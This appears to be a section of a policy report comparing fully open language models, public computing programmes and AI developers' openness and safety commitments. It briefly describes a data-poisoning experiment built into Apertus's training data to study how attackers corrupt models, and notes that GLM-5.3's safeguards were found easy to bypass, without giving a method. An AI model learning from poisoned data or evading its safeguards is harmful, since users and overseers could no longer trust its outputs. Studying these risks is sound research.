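Each of these models trailed the best open-weight models when it was released. Ai2 compared Olmo 3 with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which was then seven months old. MBZUAI reported that K2-V2 beat Qwen2.5 72B, which was 15 months old, and approached the largest Qwen3. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model was close to models from the Qwen2.5 generation. Zhipu then released GLM-5 and GLM-5.3 in 2026, while Apertus 1.5 extended an existing model. By December 2026 the fully open models were probably more than a year behind the best open-weight models, and further behind the closed ones. This estimate is rough because the lag can differ between translation, mathematics and independent work.

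### Public computing programmes

The Swiss project was possible because one public body controlled a very large machine, Alps, and gave a single team priority. Alps can supply about 94 million chip-hours a year, and the main Apertus training run used about 6% of that. During the months it ran, it occupied up to 38% of the machine's chips. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that some people dispute this use of a shared resource.

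American programmes spread their resources more widely. NSF's ACCESS programme has given researchers at more than 2,000 institutions time on shared computers, and its current funding ends in 2027. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre to run a permanent version. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and they are still defining how it will work.

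The NAIRR award pays for coordination rather than a new supercomputer. Even if all of it were spent on computing at $4 per chip-hour, it would buy 8.75 million chip-hours. An even split among 900 teams would give each about 9,700, enough to keep four chips busy for 100 days. The Apertus run took 600 times that share. NAIRR can give many academics their first access to good hardware, but it cannot support a run like Apertus unless it concentrates its resources on a few projects.

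Other public machines are large enough to train a model like Apertus. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the same type as Alps and could in principle repeat the Apertus run in about seven weeks. But a good model also requires testing many settings and data mixtures beforehand, which the Apertus team could not do thoroughly. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would take all of Alps about 11 months at the efficiency the Apertus team achieved.

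Public computing is enough to train a respectable model every year or two. To keep up with companies, a university would need several times as many chips, reserved for one team, and salaries high enough that the team's engineers stay.

### The scientific value of fully open models

Ai2 argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that publishing data and code lets outsiders study how a model came to behave as it does. If so, a fully open model can be worth more to science than its ranking suggests. Several kinds of research support this.

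One kind of study compares a model's answers with its training data. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested the arithmetic of GPT-J, a model with public training data, and counted how often each number appeared in that data. In some tests, the model was more than 70 percentage points more accurate on the most common tenth of numbers than on the rarest tenth. It had partly learned which numbers go together rather than a general method of calculation, which a test score alone would not have shown.

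Intermediate versions of a model let researchers see when a property appears during training. Springer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a small OLMo model from different points in its training to follow instructions. The copy trained on three trillion tokens ended up more than 2% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, because longer training had made the model harder to adapt. Companies usually release only the final weights, which would not have revealed the earlier peak.

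Open data also helps expose false progress. In 2025, Shao and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points. The same training did little for OLMo 2. Other researchers suspected that Qwen had already seen the test questions, but could not search its training data to check. The additional training data for K2 Think, MBZUAI's reasoning model built on Qwen, was public. A group at ETH Zurich searched it and found about half the problems from one of the mathematics tests MBZUAI had used to advertise the model.

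Developers can also set up experiments by adding text to the training data. Besides the book passages, the Apertus team added a small set of artificial examples to study data poisoning, in which an attacker publishes text designed to corrupt future models. The team released these examples so others can check whether the model learned from them. An outsider could not run this experiment on a finished model, open-weight or closed, because the examples have to be added before training.

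Openness can also matter for applications. Teo said AI Singapore chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. Ai2 reports that a national project in Denmark is building on Ai2's FlexOlmo design, which combines expertise from several organisations without pooling their sensitive data.

The argument has limits, since open weights are enough for much academic work, including studies of a network's internal calculations and of how further training changes its behaviour. Weak models are also poor subjects for some important questions. Researchers cannot observe how a model behaves during a long task if it cannot carry one out, so research on deception by capable agents needs models nearer the frontier. Findings about memorisation or the effect of rare words are more likely to carry over to larger models, but this still has to be tested.

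Few researchers can use everything that the developers publish. Repeating the large Apertus run with one change would cost another $24 million. The small version needs about a ninth of the computing, which is still far more than most research groups have. Academics instead search the published data, compare saved versions and train models with around a billion parameters. They gain most from projects such as OLMo that release small models and intermediate versions alongside the largest one.

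## Openness and safety commitments compared with other developers

Universities and non-profits trained Apertus, OLMo and the other fully open models. University spin-outs are much less open, and none of the five compared below publishes its training data. None has published a safety framework, a developer's account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Three larger companies with no university origin have one.

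### Ten developers

AI21 Labs is a borderline university spin-out. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor at Stanford, and Amnon Shashua, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, founded it in Tel Aviv in 2017 with the entrepreneur Ori Goshen, but no public record shows that either university licensed rights to the company or received shares. Its Jamba language models combine attention with layers from Mamba, a state-space model by Gu and Dao.

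Among the developers not founded from university research groups, DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris. The table compares developers' openness and safety commitments in late 2026, based only on public documents. Its last column covers tests of whether a model could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems or automate AI research.

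| Developer | Weights | Training data | Licence | Safety framework | Dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spin-outs** | | | | | |
| Zhipu | Yes (GLM-5.3) | No | Company's own | No | Hacking only |
| Black Forest Labs | Smaller models | No | Varies by model | No | None known; tests for abusive images |
| Liquid AI | Yes | No | Company's own, with a revenue limit | No | None known |
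| Inception | No | No | Paid service | No | None known |
| AI21 Labs | Yes (Jamba) | No | Varies by model | No | None known |
| **Other origin** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek | Yes (V4) | No | MIT | No | None reported for V4 |
| Mistral | Yes (Large 3) | No | Apache 2.0 | No | None reported for Large 3 |
| Meta | Llama, but not Muse Spark | No | Company's own | Yes | Weapons, hacking |
| OpenAI | Only gpt-oss | No | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Weapons, hacking, AI research |
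| Anthropic | No | No | Paid service | Yes | Weapons, hacking, AI research |

In each group, four of the five developers let the public download the weights of at least one model. Among companies near the frontier, Zhipu and DeepSeek release the weights of their most capable models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and now Meta do not.

The difference in safety frameworks is larger. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 companies, none of them a spin-out in the table. But ten companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. If three of the ten have frameworks and origin makes no difference, the probability that all three fall in the second group by chance is:

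(5/10) × (4/9) × (3/8) = 1/12

The effect of a company's origin is also hard to separate from the effects of its size and country. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American and far larger than any of the spin-outs, so they have more staff to write safety frameworks and face more scrutiny from lawmakers. Comparing companies from the same region partly corrects for this, and most of the difference then disappears. In China, Zhipu and DeepSeek both release weights and lack a safety framework, as do Black Forest Labs and Mistral in Europe.

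A larger sample would help, but far fewer spin-outs train large models than a study would need. If 80% of spin-outs and 50% of other developers released weights, a study would need about 39 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Percy Liang's centre at Stanford publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index with researchers from other universities. The index scores each developer on 100 indicators covering how the company built its model, how the model works and how people use it, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. A developer earns one point for each indicator it satisfies.

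The index measures what a company discloses, which is different from releasing weights. DeepSeek releases its model weights but scored 32 in 2025, lower than Anthropic, which releases no weights and scored 46.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
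| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that companies disclosed least about training data and compute. The team had revised its indicators and the list of companies, which may explain part of the fall.

Of the spin-outs in the table of ten developers, the index scores only AI21, which did well. But IBM, which has no university origin, scored 95, the highest result of 2025. AI21's score is also hard to attribute to its founders' academic background, because it tripled between 2023 and 2024, when the index's team began asking companies to submit reports about themselves.

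Willingness to take part may explain more of the difference in scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven companies, including AI21, submitted their own reports in 2025 and scored 54 on average. The index team compiled the reports for the other six, which averaged 25. A company that already discloses a lot has more reason to take part, so submitting a report may not have caused the whole difference.

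AI21 may also be more open because it sells mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that such companies were considerably more transparent than others, earning about five times as many points on questions about how they built their models. A bank that buys a model may need to know where the data came from, which few users of a free chatbot ask about.

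AI21 has personal ties to Stanford through Shoham and through Christopher Ré, who has advised the company and co-founded Together AI with Liang. AI21's low score in 2023 suggests that these ties did not lead to favourable treatment. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

### The AI Safety Index

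The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling future systems. The institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey. A panel of seven outside experts, six of whom hold university posts, then grades the companies. The overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4.0 points and an F worth 0.

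| Developer | Country | Overall score | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C− | D+ | D− |
| Zhipu | China | 0.88 | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
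| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Zhipu, the only university spin-out in the index, scores below the other eight companies' average of 1.32 but has the highest score of the three Chinese companies. It leads Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of an e-commerce company, by only 0.01 points, which is far too small a difference to attribute to Zhipu's origins at Tsinghua.

The reviewers considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted some preparations for handling incidents. They gave it an F for risk assessment because it had published almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. Zhipu reported GLM-5's score on finding software flaws, but presented it as a measure of ability rather than risk. The reviewers also criticised Zhipu for leaving long-term safety to the government, which one called "complete passivity".

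The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its views affect what it measures. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Zhipu returned the survey, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only corporate leader among the nine companies to sign the statement. Zhipu still got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither.

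The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of its weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The institute may credit Zhipu for these steps in its next edition, although Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards easy to bypass.

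### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework had to:

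- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable
- explain how the company would keep risks below them
- describe what the company would do if a model crossed one.

If nothing could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or release the model at all.

Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the commitments shortly before the French summit, bringing the number of signatories to 20 (MLex, 2025). By METR's count, 12 have published a framework. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The other six have published nothing similar: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American start-up Inflection AI, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

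A signatory's country predicts this failure better than whether it came out of a university. All three Chinese signatories are among the six, but only one of the six, Zhipu, has a clear university origin. The Future of Life Institute confirmed that Zhipu and Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

Zhipu signed the Seoul safety commitments but failed to publish the main document they required, a safety framework. Without it, outsiders cannot check whether the company has kept its other commitments. In 2026 Zhipu released a model with strong hacking ability but had never said publicly how much hacking ability would be too much. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no framework either, but they had not signed the commitments, so they broke no promise.

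Publishing a framework does not prove that a company is careful, either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, with scores from 8% to 35%. Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause. Anthropic had once committed to pausing alone if necessary, but its commitment now depends partly on what its competitors do.

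### The Chinese industry commitments

Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed a separate set of AI safety commitments, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published in 2024 and updated in July 2025. The academy is a research institute under China's industry ministry. Signatories promise to define baselines for safety risks, run regular security tests and assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk fields.

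These promises overlap with the Seoul commitments but are less specific. The clauses that the Future of Life Institute describes do not require each company to publish its own framework or withhold a model that is too dangerous. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as generic.

Chinese companies may also make fewer voluntary promises because they have more legal duties. They must register algorithms with the government, assess the security of public AI services before launch and label AI-generated content. Violations can cost them up to RMB50 million or 5% of turnover. But these rules mostly concern content, data and consumer protection, and no binding national rule covers the risks that the Seoul frameworks address, such as help with building weapons. Chinese law therefore does not make up for Zhipu's missing framework.

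### Laws that reach spin-outs

Western laws on advanced AI apply based on a model's training compute or the developer's revenue, regardless of whether the company came from a university.

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main duties above the thresholds |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
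| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act (since August 2025) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |

In California, a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold still has to report incidents and publish basic information about the model. The revenue test determines whether it also needs a framework. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds independent audits.

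None of the five spin-outs appears to meet the American thresholds. GLM-5's main training run used an estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% of the compute threshold, and Zhipu's 2025 revenue was roughly $100 million. Black Forest Labs had similar revenue, and the other three are probably smaller. The laws therefore widen the gap in safety frameworks by requiring them from OpenAI and Anthropic but not from the spin-outs.

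A compute threshold can also miss a capable model. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the American threshold, and GLM-5.3 shows that a company far smaller than Anthropic can build a model with strong hacking skills.

The European threshold is ten times lower, and GLM-5 reaches about two-thirds of it. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts towards the total, so Zhipu's later models may already exceed the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify this.

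Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties under the EU Act, including having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, these duties start at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Liquid AI's small LFM2.5 model is above that threshold, by the earlier estimate. Models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but Liquid AI probably cannot use this exemption because larger companies must pay for its licence.

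A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies signed it at the start, while Meta refused, arguing that it would restrict innovation. Black Forest Labs is the only one of the five spin-outs on the European Commission's April 2026 list of signatories. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic are also on the list, but DeepSeek is not. Black Forest Labs probably signed in part because it is based in Germany and cannot avoid European law.

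Black Forest Labs' signature on the Code of Practice has limited bearing on dangerous capabilities, because the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright matter more for an image generator of ordinary size. The European Commission announced that Black Forest Labs also signed a 2026 code on marking AI-generated content, along with Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta.

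### Explanations for openness

A company's origin can't fully explain how open it is, because openness often changes after the founding. Zhipu kept its largest GLM-4 model closed in 2024 but released larger models openly in 2025. Meta released its Llama models openly for years, then kept Muse Spark closed. OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its main language models after GPT-2, then released gpt-oss with open weights in 2025.

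Professors and doctoral students build their careers on publishing, and they may bring the habit into a company. If this academic norm were the main cause of spin-outs' openness, they would start out open and become more closed as investors and commercial managers gained influence. They would also publish data and code, not only weights, because other researchers need them to repeat the work.

The five spin-outs do not follow this pattern. Black Forest Labs withheld its best model from its first day, Inception has never released Mercury's weights, and Zhipu became more open as it grew. Academic norms better explain why founders publish papers than whether their companies release models. Gu and Dao released Mamba while they held university posts, but Gu's company, Cartesia, does not release its voice model.

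Good researchers often want their work to be visible, so a company can attract them by letting them publish. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave this as one reason for openness in a 2024 interview. If recruitment explains openness, companies of any origin should release papers, code and small models, but not necessarily their best product. Google and OpenAI fit this pattern reasonably well. But recruitment does not explain why Zhipu and DeepSeek give away their largest models, since a good paper might attract the same people.

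Some developers may release their models openly because their market position is weak. A developer that cannot sell as many subscriptions as OpenAI loses little by giving its model away, and it may gain users, free improvements and customers for related services. If this is the reason, companies will become more open when they fall behind and more closed when they catch up.

Several changes in openness are consistent with companies responding to competition. OpenAI released gpt-oss after DeepSeek's open models became popular. Zhipu adopted the MIT licence in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. The US government's CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, but closed American models were still ahead of it. GLM-5.3 matched a leading closed model on one hacking test. Zhipu delayed releasing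 its weights, and the model's download page shows that the company replaced the MIT licence with one of its own. Concern about misuse could explain the delay and the new licence equally well.

Inception is an exception because it is fully closed despite being small and far from the frontier. Its speed comes from an unusual design, and publishing the weights would let any cloud company sell the same fast service.

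China's government encourages open-source AI, partly to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. US export controls add to the incentive, since a Chinese developer short of chips can let foreign companies run its models on their own hardware. If national policy explains openness, Chinese developers should release weights whether or not they began in a university, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all do. Policy explains the timing less well, because Zhipu kept its largest GLM-4 model closed while DeepSeek, under the same government, was releasing its own.

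Market position and national policy together explain more of these cases than academic norms do, but their effects are hard to separate because the leading closed developers are American and most of their open competitors are Chinese. They would be easier to separate if a Chinese company overtook the American developers. If that company kept releasing its best weights, policy or principle would be the more likely reason. If it stopped while the government still favoured openness, the more likely reason would be its market position.
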